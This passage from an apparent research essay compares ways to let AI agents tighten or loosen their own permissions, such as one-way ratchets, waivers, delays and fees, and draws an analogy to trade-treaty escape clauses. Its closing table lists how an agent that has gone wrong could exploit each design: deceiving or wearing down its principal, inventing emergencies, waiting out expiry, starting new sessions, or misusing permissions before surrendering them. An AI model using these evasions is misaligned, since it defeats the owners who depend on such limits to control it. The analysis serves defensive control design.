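Shrinking one agent's permissions over time is closer to a true one-way limit. agent-iam-ratchet's *AI permissions that only shrink*, the web page of an open-source tool, describes a session in which an agent starts with permission to read, write, delete and execute. Opening a confidential file permanently removes permission to delete and execute, and opening a more sensitive one also removes permission to write. Helpers that the agent creates later inherit these restrictions. In the project's sample code, however, a new session starts with whatever permissions its creator lists,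 so the limit's permanence depends on the rules about who can start a session.

Several designs include an official way to lift a restriction. The design in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) marks a session as sensitive once it contains confidential data. Removing the mark requires either an explicit waiver or software that reliably deletes the secrets; cleaning up the text is not enough. In *The Agent Operating System*, an agent that needs broader authority must get a new grant from an independent authority.

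In *Agent-ZTA* (2026), an agent can lose all its authority when the security of someone further up the chain is in doubt. The system doesn't have to delete the agent's credential, and can later reassess what the agent may do within its original grant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent keep its access only while it meets certain measures of trust.

With all of these, the agent's reluctance depends on how reliably it expects to get warranted permissions back, and the protection depends on how hard it is to get permissions back without good reason.

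### Treaties with escape clauses

Governments face a similar choice when they promise to keep tariffs low without knowing which industries will later demand protection. Many trade agreements therefore contain escape clauses, which let a country suspend a promise without leaving the treaty.

*The optimal design of international trade institutions* models countries that repeatedly set trade barriers under uncertain political pressure. An escape clause lets a country temporarily break its obligations if it accepts a penalty that the parties agreed on beforehand. In the model, the clause makes agreements easier to reach and more durable, as long as the penalty is neither too small nor too large.

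The invoice agent responds to a fee in the same way, tightening its limit now only if the fee for lifting it is below 2.5. However, a fee discourages misuse only if the agent cares about paying it. Parkinson and colleagues observe that an AI agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so their system withdraws all borrowed permissions when the budget runs out.

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether states promise more when they have an escape route, because they thought there was little evidence for this claim. The escape route they studied was antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. States whose laws let them impose these duties were more likely to join the World Trade Organization. These states also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice,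 so they were not just making promises that they planned to escape.

This is evidence that a way out can increase commitment, but other governments can see when a state uses an escape clause and object. A firm's owner may not notice that an agent has loosened its limit until the money is gone.

### The designs compared

The thresholds in this table come from the two-period example.

| Design | How much deterrence remains | What an agent that has gone wrong could still do |
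|---|---|---|
| Nobody can loosen the limit | All of it | Misuse the permissions it kept |
| The principal can loosen it | None if the agent expects prompt help at least half the time | Deceive the principal or wear them down |
| The limit expires | None if it ends before the news matters | Wait, or find a way to start a new session |
| The agent can loosen it after a delay | Little if the delay is under 15 days | Ask early and hope that nobody notices |
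| The agent can loosen it for a fee | Little if the fee is below 2.5 | Pay, if it doesn't care about the fee |
| The agent tightens in small steps | Little for permissions it rarely needs urgently, but all of it for the rest | Misuse what it has not yet given up |
| The principal rewards tightening | None if the reward is large enough | Give up only permissions that it doesn't need |
| The principal compensates for bad news | None if compensation covers more than half the loss | Invent emergencies |
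| The agent does privileged work first | Little if most of the work can move | Misuse the permission before giving it up |
| The agent starts at the tightest setting | None at first, but some reluctance to return borrowed permissions | Borrow often and accumulate approvals |
| Someone else imposes the limit | None, unless the agent can influence the decision | Hide what it knows and exploit limits that are too loose |
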